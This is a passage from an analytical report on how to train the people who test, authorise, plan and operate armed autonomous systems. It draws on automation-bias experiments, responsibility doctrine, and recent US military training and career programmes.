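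Such a *handler* does not need to understand every calculation inside the system. Wood argues that familiarity matters more, as it does with a dog, because it helps people sense that something is wrong when there is no time to study an explanation. This would help in the harvest example, because somebody who had watched the detector mistake a front loader for a gun barrel would be wary of a tractor in any season.

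Wood does not estimate what this would require. As a rough guess for the search aircraft, suppose engineers retrain the detector every two weeks and 100 operators each spend two days on every retraining. Each operator would spend 52 days a year on this, nearly a quarter of their working time. Together they would spend 5,200 days, or about 24 full-time staff. If ten operators attended and briefed the rest, attendance would take 520 days, but most operators would again learn second-hand. The manufacturer would also have to let soldiers into its workshop and show them its data, and the army would have to keep people with one system for years, which Hawley says it did not manage with Patriot crews.

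Wood acknowledges that dogs and machines differ in several ways. A fault in shared software can affect a whole fleet, whereas one dog's mistake does not spread to other dogs. Dogs may misbehave out of fear or frenzy, while machines fail because of bad data, programming errors or jamming, so a handler must watch for different warning signs. Soldiers can also become too attached to robots. Wood cites a report of one who ran 164 feet (50 metres) under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, although a main reason for using robots is to keep soldiers out of danger.

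Relying on a handler's intuition has deeper problems. A nervous dog usually looks nervous, but a detector can give a tractor a score of 0.98 with no outward sign of trouble. Handlers also have few chances to learn from rare errors. If the aircraft attacks a tractor once in 500 missions, a handler who has flown 100 missions has about an 18 per cent chance of having seen it happen. And after an update, what a handler learned from the old detector may no longer apply.

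Wood concedes that familiarity alone may not make a system's behaviour predictable and that handlers also need some technical knowledge. The most valuable part of the proposal is probably the time spent trying to break the system, because handlers see dozens of failures they might never meet on missions. The proposal seems feasible for a few operators of each important system, but not for every soldier who launches a cheap drone.

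### When ignorance is an excuse

Wood holds handlers responsible for what their systems do, as dog handlers are for their dogs. Whether this is fair depends on whether the handlers acted knowingly (philosophers call this the *knowledge condition*), though ignorance excuses only those who could not reasonably have found out.

The main difficulty is deciding what people ought to have known. The duty to find out is stronger when the possible harm is serious, when something suggests that information is missing, and when it is easy to ask. The planner in the harvest example is about to send an armed aircraft over farmland and could phone the test team in five minutes, so not having been told about tractors is a weak excuse. It is a much better excuse for an operator who joins the unit that evening and receives a checklist that doesn't mention them.

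Others have a corresponding duty to tell. Testers who mention tractors only on page 140 of a classified annex have not really warned anyone. In the Patriot case, the crews had little reason to suspect the system and no obvious way to learn about the test results. The people who wrote their training and procedures were better placed to ask about the results, and those who had them could more easily have insisted that they be passed on. If anyone was to blame for not knowing, it was more likely these people than the crews.

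The law applies a similar idea to commanders. Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, they can be criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Additional Protocol I extends this to commanders who had information that should have led them to conclude that crimes were happening. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, covers military commanders who "should have known". Lawyers often read this as a stricter standard, under which commanders cannot protect themselves by avoiding information. The United States has not joined the Rome Statute either.

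The doctrine of command responsibility fits robots poorly because it concerns other people's crimes, and a robot cannot commit a crime. If the search aircraft kills a farmer because of an honest and reasonable mistake, the operator has probably not committed one either, so there is nothing for the commander to have prevented or punished. It makes more sense to judge commanders on their own decision to use the robot. If a commander reads that the aircraft attacks tractors and then sends it over farmland again with the same limits, the commander is answerable for that choice.

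### Why the nearest operator gets the blame

The people blamed for a failure are not always those who knew most about its causes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who takes the blame for failures that a much larger organisation produced. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas this one protects the reputation of the machine and of those who built and bought it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) applies the idea to people who supervise swarms of drones. Elish worked from histories of accidents, which can show that this happens but not how often.

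The F/A-18 shootdown fits the pattern fairly well. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after its launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight and the reprimand unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. According to research that Longo cites, a supervisor needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions to provide effective oversight. The director nominally had the power to stop the interceptor. Whether the director had the facts is much less clear, since the display showed an incoming missile and the order had an effect that the director evidently did not expect.

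By contrast, the Tornado inquiry found that the crew had complied with their rules of engagement. It listed eight contributory factors, from the classification criteria to the planning of air routes, and the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause. Investigators can therefore avoid making the operator a crumple zone for blame if they ask how the situation arose as well as who pressed the button.

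But "no single cause" can become an excuse for holding no one responsible. After the *Gettysburg* shootdown, the Navy said it had taken "appropriate accountability actions", as quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Readers can't tell from that phrase whether the actions reached the people who had left the IFF unrepaired. An operator who has a minute to check each flag but approves them all without looking also deserves blame, however badly others did their jobs.

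### Does it help to assign responsibility by role?

Longo describes how each person involved in an AI system can point to somebody else. The designers only built an early version, the data scientists only picked the best measure of performance, the quality inspectors found that the system met its requirements, and the operators say that it acted by itself. One remedy is to write down beforehand what each role must answer for. Longo offers an example for teams of humans and drone swarms, shortened here:

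| Role | Answers for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Interface engineers | Showing uncertainty and data faithfully | Design reviews, test records, audits |
| Operator | Monitoring, interpreting, deciding when to step in | Mission logs, after-action reviews |
| Mission commander | Lawful objectives, acceptable risk, authorising use | Authorisation records, debriefs |
| Organisation | Procedures, training, division of roles, evaluation | Compliance reviews, audits |

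In the harvest example, everyone in this table could do their part and the aircraft could still kill a farmer. The engineers display the detector's score and the original picture. The operator checks both, but from above the front loader looks like a gun barrel. The commander authorises a lawful mission inside every written limit. The organisation has procedures, has trained its operators and reviews its missions. The mistake happened when "farm machinery" became "the harvest" as the information passed between offices, and nobody in the table is responsible for checking for such changes.

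The table also has no row for testers or for lawyers who review weapons, although the warning came from the testers and its wording changed after it left the lawyers. Adding those rows would help, but each person would still answer only for their own document, so somebody also has to answer for the handovers. Before the aircraft enters service, that person would trace every warning in the test report to the limit, the procedure and the lesson that deal with it, then ask a few operators what they would do about a tractor in spring. The senior officer who signs for the robot in Champagne and Tonkens' proposal could do this job if given the authority to delay fielding.

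This is close to Longo's condition, taken from work on meaningful human control, that at least one responsible person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and their own part in its effects. One person may be unable to understand all of a large system, but they can still check that every warning has gone somewhere, much as an auditor can follow the money through a company without knowing how to run it.

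Even a careful check will miss things. Longo takes four problems from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci. After a robot causes harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame, nobody who can explain the decision, and no explanation for the public. Beforehand, there may have been nobody with enough awareness, ability and motivation to prevent the harm. Assigning responsibility by role can do a lot about the last three problems, because it gives named people a reason to look for what might go wrong and records to explain what happened. It cannot solve the first if everyone took reasonable care, because blaming anyone would then be unjust.

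The remaining gap is narrower than the one Matthias described, and it is not unique to robots. A bridge can collapse even though competent engineers designed and inspected it. The state that sent the aircraft can still investigate openly, compensate the farmer's family and change the rule about the harvest. Anyone who has received the incident report and still sends the aircraft over farmland under the old rule can no longer claim ignorance.

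## Does training make people better at judging when to rely on a machine?

Even if every operator receives the warning about tractors, it prevents a wrong strike only if they apply it when a tractor appears on the screen. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how training, knowledge and experience affect people's decisions about when to rely on a machine. Most of their volunteers were students or members of the public, and they worked with simulated machines.

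### Facts, predictions and actions

Training can improve an operator's general knowledge of AI, ability to predict a particular system's errors, and ability to act correctly under time pressure. These are easy to confuse. An operator may know that detectors learn from labelled pictures without knowing that one particular detector wrongly flags tractors with front loaders. An operator who can predict that error in a classroom may still approve the tractor with 15 seconds to decide and three other aircraft to watch, so acting correctly under time pressure needs its own test.

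*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which people's estimates of a machine's reliability differed greatly from how they acted on its advice. Eighty students used a flight simulator to follow a moving target with a joystick, watch four gauges and press buttons at certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the gauges and the map were always right and that the aid was not. The aid's recommendations were right 94 per cent of the time, but these students estimated about 82 per cent on average. They still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. They had, if anything, too low an opinion of the aid, but this did not help them notice when it was wrong.

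Students with the aid also missed, on average, 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 0.18. Yet the aid raised the share of events handled correctly from about 84% to 89%. If training had simply made students distrust the aid, they could have lost that benefit.

### Does knowing more about AI help?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, looked at pictures of military aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, an AI program or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random,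 and people could change their first answer.

Horowitz and Kahn scored people's background in AI on two quiz questions and on their experience of hearing about, using and programming it. They estimated that people with the lowest scores switched their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with moderate scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. This suggests that people's willingness to follow a machine rises with a little knowledge of AI and falls with a lot.

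Some of the advice was right, so people who switched less often were not necessarily judging better. How accurately people used the advice is more informative. Among those who had done badly in the practice rounds, this accuracy rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. However, Horowitz and Kahn measured knowledge of AI and did not teach it, so people who knew more may have differed in other ways. The sample also included few real experts, as only 25 of the 9,016 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The curve gives instructors some reason to worry that a one-hour introduction could make beginners more trusting, but nobody in this experiment took such a course.

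In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) report adding six modules on using AI to a six-week robotics programme for the US Navy and teaching it to two groups of 13 trainees. Eight trainees in the first group came from community colleges, not the Navy. The modules covered what AI can do, data quality, bias, troubleshooting and similar subjects, and included practice on simulated systems.

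Trainees scored higher on short quizzes after the modules than before. In the second group the p-value was 0.0002, meaning a gain this large would almost never appear if the modules had no effect. But the questions were the same both times, so some of the gain may have come from remembering them.

Bogart and colleagues also tested general *AI literacy*, the knowledge and skill people need to use AI sensibly. The first group answered 30 multiple-choice questions, such as which research field is part of AI. For the second group, the team replaced 17 of them with 13 new ones closer to practical work. Neither group's score improved significantly (p = 0.165 and p = 0.28).

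These flat scores are weak evidence that the course failed. The groups were tiny, and the paper gives two different figures, 3 and 12, for how many first-group trainees took the final test. Some questions were also out of date, such as one that assumed people were better than AI at proving theorems. The second group did significantly worse on questions about handling data after the course, although it had practised this work. Bogart and colleagues point out that the course did not emphasise the terminology.

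A third test seemed more useful. Trainees read about situations at work and said what was wrong or what to do next. In one, engineers' vague maintenance reports made poor labels for a model that predicts landing-gear failures. Scores on this test had a correlation of 0.61 with success at a practical task, compared with 0.43 for the general test. In the practical task, people photographed objects with a robot's camera and trained a detector to find them. But only ten people had all the scores, so the true value of the 0.61 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.9. Trainees also took the scenario test only once, after the course, so we can't tell from it whether the course improved their judgment.

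### Meeting the machine's failures

An instructor can let people experience a machine's failure instead of telling them that it can fail. A Berlin laboratory has tested this with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raises the alarm when something breaks, names the fault and recommends a repair. Operators can check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but have to click on each reading to see it.

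Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students on this system and excluded one who ignored instructions. They warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid worked perfectly during training. For the other half, it failed to report two of ten faults, and the experimenter made sure they noticed.

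Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. When it first failed to report a fault, 80 per cent of the students who had only received the warning overlooked the fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had met such failures in training. The groups were small, so these figures probably represent eight people out of ten and two out of eleven. By the second unreported fault, the difference had almost gone (22 and 18 per cent). The first group had apparently learned from one failure during the session what the others had learned in training. An operator of the search aircraft who had to learn this on the job might kill a farmer in the process.

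The benefit was also limited to the kind of failure students had seen in training. At the end the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had seen the aid miss faults watched the system more closely between alarms but did not check the aid's diagnoses more carefully. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look for faults more often when the aid raised no alarm.

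For the search aircraft, this suggests that practice with false flags on tractors would teach operators to examine flags, but that they would need separate practice at finding tanks the detector missed. The result also supports Hawley's advice that Patriot crews should practise on difficult cases instead of routine drills, but those cases have to cover each way the system fails.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested the same idea with 88 engineering students, using a wrong diagnosis as the failure. All had passed a test of finding faults without the aid. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it (4.5 per cent), compared with 9 of the other 44 (20.4 per cent).

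The effect may not last long. For some students only five correct diagnoses came before the final wrong one, and for others 20, spread over two hours:

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

After the machine had worked reliably for two hours, having met an earlier failure made a difference of only one person. The numbers are too small to prove that the benefit wore off, and students who had met a failure kept checking slightly more of the relevant readings throughout (97 per cent against 92). But an army that shows its operators one failure on the first day of a course should not assume that they will still be on guard a month later.

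Checking is not always enough, either. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Most of these five seem not to have properly taken in what they saw. An operator who opened the original picture without properly taking it in would still appear careful in a log that records only whether the picture was opened.

### Lessons, prompts and accountability

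Planting failures takes time and equipment, so a good explanation would be more convenient if it worked as well. In a second experiment, Skitka tested three kinds of instruction on 144 students, who used the same flight simulator alone or in pairs. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's recommendations against the instruments, and a second group that they had to. The third group also had to check, but received an explanation of automation bias and the errors it causes as well.

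| Instruction | Wrong recommendations followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, and here is how people go wrong | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a statistically significant difference. It cut these errors by about a third, a good result for a few minutes of teaching, but the students still followed 43 per cent of the wrong recommendations. If the aircraft wrongly flagged ten vehicles as tanks and an operator approved the same share, it would have permission to attack about four of them.

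The explanation did not reduce the number of events that students missed when the aid failed to flag them. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation nor adding a second crew member affected either kind of error. Seating another person at the screen may therefore not make the search aircraft safer.

Another approach is to hold people accountable for their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a simulated combat task in which 52 undergraduates identified targets with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors than those with the more reliable one, but only when the experimenters did not hold them accountable.

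Accountability helped professionals less. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly automated aircraft in airline-type scenarios, imposing accountability had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. The feeling may have made them careful, or careful pilots may tend to feel accountable. If the second explanation is right, requiring operators to sign for each strike will identify who is responsible but may not improve their decisions.

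*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such research by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is consistent with the Berlin experiments, in which Manzey took part, if "prevented" means eliminated. Training substantially reduced some errors in those experiments, but in every one some trained people still made a mistake by following the machine.

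### A comparison with West Point cadets

Few of these experiments involved military personnel. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft-identification task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

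On the easier pictures, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, and the civilians in 9 per cent. The advice was wrong in only about half of those trials, so when it was wrong, cadets followed it roughly 8 per cent of the time and civilians 18 per cent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often after advice from an extensively tested adviser as after advice from one still in testing, whereas this information made almost no difference to the civilians. Operators who read a tester's report will also need to take account of how thoroughly the machine was tested.

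Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's education may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The academy selects its students, so the cadets may have differed from the civilians before any training. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent correct in practice, while the civilians got 52 per cent, about what they would have scored by guessing. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and AI background, so skill at the task is probably not the whole explanation.

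Cadets scored much higher on AI background, but AI background did not predict errors in that analysis. It should have if lessons about AI were the main reason for the cadets' better judgment. General military training, or the kind of person who gets into West Point, could matter more.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice equally often, in about 45 per cent of trials. Since only about half of the advice was correct, this would mean that people turned down nine in ten correct recommendations. Judging by the number of trials, the count seems to include people whose first answer was already right and so had nothing to change. It would therefore be premature to conclude that military education has no effect on disuse.

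### What each kind of training changed

The experiments line up as follows if one asks separately about facts, predictions and actions.

| Training or experience | Facts about AI | Predicting a system's errors | Acting correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI modules in the Navy course | Better on module quizzes, no clear change on general tests | Not measured before and after | Not measured before and after |
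| Warning that the aid may fail | Not measured | Not measured | Most students still missed the first unreported fault |
| Meeting unreported faults | Not measured | Not measured directly | Fewer faults missed, wrong diagnoses still followed |
| Meeting a wrong diagnosis | Not measured | Trust fell, predictions not measured | Fewer wrong diagnoses followed |
| Explanation of automation bias | Not measured | Not measured | Fewer wrong recommendations followed, as many events missed |
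| West Point education (not randomised) | Higher than civilians | Not measured | Fewer wrong recommendations followed |

The evidence is strongest for practice with failures, at least soon after the training. Explaining the bias helps somewhat and takes little effort. There is no good evidence here that teaching people about AI in general, without other training, makes them act better.

The middle column is nearly empty, although operators of the search aircraft would benefit most from knowing which vehicles its detector gets wrong. The Berlin students evidently learned something of this kind, since they became wary only of the function that had failed. But nobody asked them to predict the aid's next error. An experimenter could easily test this, for example by showing trainees 50 pictures and asking which ones the detector will get wrong. Only understanding the machine would help an operator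 reject the tractors without also rejecting the tanks, and without such a test it is hard to tell whether trained people do better because they have that understanding or because they have become more suspicious in general.

### When practice disappears

Training can also lose its effect because the machine takes over the work that kept people's skills fresh. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated of several aids. The amount of work an aid takes over may therefore matter as much as whether people have an aid at all.

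Skill at rejecting false flags could fade in a similar way. An operator in report mode needs about 20 missions over the smaller search area, with ordinary traffic, to get the practice that one mission over the original area provided. Operators then need another source of practice, perhaps recorded flights.

Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argues that soldiers can lose moral skill. Following Aristotle, she holds that people become honest, brave or compassionate by repeatedly acting that way, at first with guidance from someone who already does it well. A soldier learns when to hold fire by making such decisions and being corrected. If machines make the decisions, soldiers lose that practice, and an operator with a veto will eventually be judging a kind of decision they have never made. Vallor considers this a loss even if machines choose targets as well as people do, because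 moral skill is valuable in itself and helps distinguish a professional soldier from a mercenary or a criminal.

One reply is that soldiers have little time for moral reflection anyway. Vallor answers that this is why they need expertise, since an expert can quickly see what a situation calls for, and that a force is in trouble if nobody in the chain of command can do this. Another reply is that people could practise in simulators. Vallor considers it highly questionable whether a simulation has enough moral weight. Her doubt is reasonable, because nobody dies in a simulator, but it is untested. The Berlin experiments show that simulated failures can at least change how people check a machine.

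The most serious reply is that machines which make fewer mistakes would save lives. The roboticist Ron Arkin points out that robots do not act out of anger, fear or revenge. Vallor grants that any moral assessment would have to count fewer civilian deaths, and it is hard to see how an army could justify extra deaths to keep its soldiers in practice. Her argument works better as advice on how to automate. She suggests using automated methods only where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate, and leaving real decisions to people everywhere else. She also thinks AI could improve moral skill, for instance by pointing out morally important features of a battlefield or giving soldiers feedback on their habits. On this view, report mode has an advantage that error rates don't measure, because the operator still decides whether to attack each vehicle.

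Vallor accepts that whether a given technology erodes skill is an empirical question, and she offers no measurements. The total amount of moral practice may not shrink. A planner who keeps the search away from a village also makes a moral decision, though at a desk and with nobody in view. Vallor considers a similar suggestion, that software engineers could acquire the skill in place of soldiers, and objects that studying ethics and law does not replace practice. Her objection applies less to planners, because they make such choices regularly, provided someone tells them how those choices turned out.

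### From students to combat

The direction of these results probably carries over to soldiers better than the size of the effects does. Professional pilots follow faulty automation too, so the problem is not just that students are inexperienced or don't care. Soldiers, like students, also seem likely to learn more from a failure they have experienced than from one they were told about. But there is no good way to convert a drop from 20 to 4.5 per cent in a simulated spacecraft into a figure for the search aircraft.

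Operators work under different conditions from the students in these experiments. The students could always find out whether the aid was right, because their gauges were correct. An operator who doubts a flag often has only a blurred picture from the same camera that misled the detector, and a habit of checking helps less without an independent source to check against. The laboratory aids also failed often, three times in 14 faults in Bahner's experiment, because researchers need failures to study. An operator whose aircraft rarely fails may go for months without a reminder that it can. The researchers also usually tested people within hours of training them.

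Combat adds fear, fatigue and the knowledge that a missed tank may kill friends. It is unclear whether these make operators better or worse at judging when to rely on a machine. An operator who takes the stakes seriously may check its suggestions more carefully than a student paid 70 euros, while an exhausted one may approve them all. The West Point experiment doesn't settle this, because its cadets identified drawings of aircraft in an online survey that took a median of 12 minutes.

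There is even less evidence for the other roles. None of these experiments trained a weapons tester, a military lawyer or a mission planner and then measured how good their decisions were. The Navy course comes closest for testers, since its trainees collected pictures and trained a detector, but it prepared them to operate robots. Operators are easier to study because an experimenter can have the machine flag something wrongly and see within seconds whether they reject the flag, while a planner's mistake may not be discovered for months, if ever.

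## How is training for these roles organised, and how could it be?

Armed forces have to prepare people for these roles before better experiments are available. In the United States, much of the recent effort has gone into creating careers for robot specialists and teaching troops to fly small drones. People who decide how to use the drones may get much less training. In the Marine Corps, a sergeant can qualify to plan the use of attack drones in two days, while the courses for flying one take 25 days.

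### Careers for robot specialists

In 2024 the US Navy created a career for enlisted sailors who operate, maintain and manage robotic systems. It was the first of its kind in the American armed services, according to EIN Presswire's *Navy Pins First Robotics Warfare Specialist*. Admiral Lisa Franchetti, then head of the Navy, also wanted a team that could give feedback on machine learning, which is part of a tester's work.

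The Army has a drone specialty for enlisted soldiers, 15X, and a warrant officer specialty for robotics technicians, 390A. Warrant officers are technical experts who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers. Task & Purpose's *The Army is planning for a new robotics technician MOS* reports that, before the specialty was approved, the Army's special warfare school wanted the technicians to plan robotic operations, fit them into the wider battle and manage the supply of expendable machines. More senior technicians would advise commanders, so they would influence the limits on a robot as well as its use.

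Officers have a separate route. Sampson (2025), in *Army stands up AI, machine-learning career field for officers*, reported that officers who transfer to the new field, 49B, receive graduate-level training and practise on AI-enabled systems. The Army wants them to work on tasks such as targeting, logistics and fielding robots. Such an officer could explain a test report to a commander, provided the officer is with the unit when it needs the explanation.

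On 1 October 2026, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the Army to add posts for its 15X and 390A specialists to all applicable units, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). Army staff must also work out how to fit autonomous systems into at least six kinds of unit, from armour to engineers, and the service is to prioritise fielding several types of these systems by fiscal year 2028. MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026) reports that Fort Rucker in Alabama has become the Army's centre for drone autonomy, and that Army corps will try out units such as an autonomous artillery battery and an autonomous armoured reconnaissance company. Those trials could show what the new specialists need to learn, but the Army must start filling the posts before it has the results.

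The other services may soon have to follow. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo that the leaders of Project Agincourt issued on 30 November. The memo set a deadline of 4 December 2026 for directing the services on career fields and ratings for robotics. The project was then to consult Congress on the new command's powers by the end of the year and put forward a commander by 7 January 2027. Four days is enough time to issue an instruction, but the services will need much longer to work out what a robotics specialist should be able to do.

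Congress may create such careers. Section 917 of the Senate committee's defence bill would authorise a robotics command with its own budget line, dedicated career fields and authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review. Only the Senate version contains this provision, and it may be dropped from the final law.

Dedicated careers would address one of Hawley's complaints about Patriot, that soldiers moved to other jobs before they became proficient. But if the same command managed operators' careers and ran the operational tests, people could become reluctant to report faults. An operator who reported that the search aircraft keeps attacking tractors would be giving bad news to the people who choose their next job.

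Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch in 2024, and in February 2025 it opened a joint centre with NATO in Bydgoszcz, Poland, to turn lessons from the war into training. NATO's standard STANAG 4670 covers minimum training for people who fly uncrewed aircraft. Britain's defence directive on dependable AI makes senior officers in the main defence organisations responsible for overseeing its use. These arrangements could all support training on learned components, but none guarantees that an operator knows what a particular detector gets wrong.

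### What the Marine Corps teaches

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Approved Training Requirements for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2025) is unusually detailed. It set up six pilot courses and eight certifications, mainly for commercially available drones that the service buys outside its long-term programmes. The table shows the initial versions of five courses, which the service expected to revise with experience. The sixth, for payload instructors, was still in development.

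| Course | Length | Entry requirement | What graduates may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic drone operator | 10 days | Online module and 20 simulator hours | Fly unarmed drones |
| Attack drone operator | 15 days | Basic operator certificate | Use armed drones |
| Payload specialist | 5 days | None | Arm drones |
| Attack drone instructor | 10 days | Attack operator and payload certificates, 100 simulator hours, 25 flying hours | Teach and certify operators and leaders |
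| Attack drone leader | 2 days | Rank of sergeant or above | Plan how a unit uses attack drones |

The leaders' course covers threats, what the systems can do, and how to coordinate drones with other weapons and moving troops. It makes some sense that this course is shorter than the pilots', because leaders already have military experience and a hand-flown drone depends mostly on its pilot's skill. A shorter course for leaders would make much less sense with the search aircraft, which flies itself. In attack mode, the choice of area largely determines how many tractors it strikes. As units delegate more to the machine, they should move training time from flying to planning.

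The U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026) requires every active-duty and reserve Marine to complete a 45-minute online course on AI in general by 31 December 2026. The course teaches awareness rather than technical expertise. It is meant to motivate Marines to keep experimenting with AI tools so that they can work faster, while staying aware of the risks. The Marine Corps records who has completed it.

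A 45-minute course is a quick way to give a whole force some shared vocabulary. But completion records don't measure whether the course has made beginners too trusting, a risk that Horowitz and Kahn's results raised. The service could test a sample of Marines before and after the longer courses due in fiscal year 2027.

The Marine Corps also has a way to turn field experience into lessons, described in *TECOM establishes Marine Corps Robotics Integration Group and Counter Drone Team*, which DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, published in July 2026. Specialist teams try out drones and tactics and tell the new Robotics Integration Group what works. The group writes the courses and sets the standards for certificates. Regional hubs teach the courses and report back what they learn. The same system could also be used to share a list of objects that fool a detector, if somebody makes one.

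### Who trains the testers and lawyers?

Test pilot schools are the most established model for training testers. They teach experienced pilots and engineers to plan flight tests and judge the results. The US Air Force Test Pilot School also operates the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI software has flown in mock dogfights with safety pilots on board. The school's full course lasts almost a year, which suits a few leading testers but not every soldier who has to judge a drone in the field.

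Lawyers and policy staff have less guidance, since Directive 3000.09 sets out no particular preparation for them. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps manage education on the department's AI guidelines, could help but is short of staff. It had filled three of its 10 authorised posts as of February 2026, according to the GAO review that KJZZ reported in October. The Pentagon told the auditors that it was unlikely to fill the others. It agreed with their recommendation to address the shortage but had not acted on it by 22 October.

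Officials from six of the 10 AI projects in the review said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in an operational environment. This is partly reassuring, because a team that looks properly will usually find some. The risks should also help instructors decide what to teach. But on the three projects whose officials were unsure about monitoring after fielding, instructors may keep teaching outdated risks.

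The department's working council on responsible AI, where staff might have shared such lessons, also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials in four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had in that period. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete.

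It is also unclear whom to train. The GAO asked Congress to consider requiring the Pentagon to follow an older recommendation to assign someone to identify its AI workforce on a set timetable, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. A list based on job titles would probably include the engineer who trains a detector but leave out the planner who draws its search area.

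### A core that everyone takes

A training programme could use much of what already exists. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is a toolkit from the University of Southern Denmark, published with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. It divides human agency into three abilities: to understand a system well enough to foresee its effects, to decide in time what to do, and to act in a way that changes how the system is used. The project asked 49 people from technical, military, legal and political fields what would help. Their advice is informed opinion, and the toolkit does not measure whether training based on it works.

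The toolkit recommends training for everyone involved with a system, including policymakers and developers, and describes it as particularly vital for senior military decision-makers. Arguello (2026) argues in a policy brief that states should go beyond generic training and build practical capacities for judgment, evaluation and supervision.

The Marine Corps' online course is a precedent for a common core that reaches everyone. A core for people who work with armed robots could take half a day and consist mostly of exercises. Trainees would calculate how many of the search aircraft's flags will be wrong in each of two areas. They would look at 20 flagged vehicles and guess which ones the detector misidentified. They would explain the difference between "unreliable near decoys" and "not tested in towns", because if a lawyer and an operator read those phrases differently, the operator will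 not follow the limit the lawyer meant to set.

### A track for each role

After the core, people need practice in their own work. The Marine courses already give separate certificates to those who fly a drone, arm it and plan its use. The service also lets its hubs certify experienced Marines against a performance checklist, which is a good precedent for judging people by what they can do. For the search aircraft, the tasks might be:

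| Role | Task | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Find a hidden weakness in 1,000 recorded results | The weakness, the conditions where it appears, and what nobody tested |
| Lawyer | Write conditions for using the aircraft from an incomplete test report | A limit or a question for every gap |
| Planner | Choose between two search areas | A forecast of false flags that a simulated mission bears out |
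| Engineer | Choose the detector's threshold | The number of extra tractors attacked for each extra tank found |
| Operator | Sort 40 flags and abort two attacks | Few wrong approvals, few lost tanks, both aborts in time |
| Commander | Accept or refuse a proposed mission | A written reason and an expected result |

The tasks resemble the written scenarios in the Navy robotics course, which seemed to be a better guide to practical performance than general questions about AI. Someone has to prepare an answer for each task and check it with experts, since there may be several good ways to limit an aircraft. A simple checklist would make marking easier, but the AutoPractices toolkit warns against testers merely ticking off legal and ethical requirements. Trainees could do the same by learning which phrases an examiner likes.

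### Simulators that make mistakes

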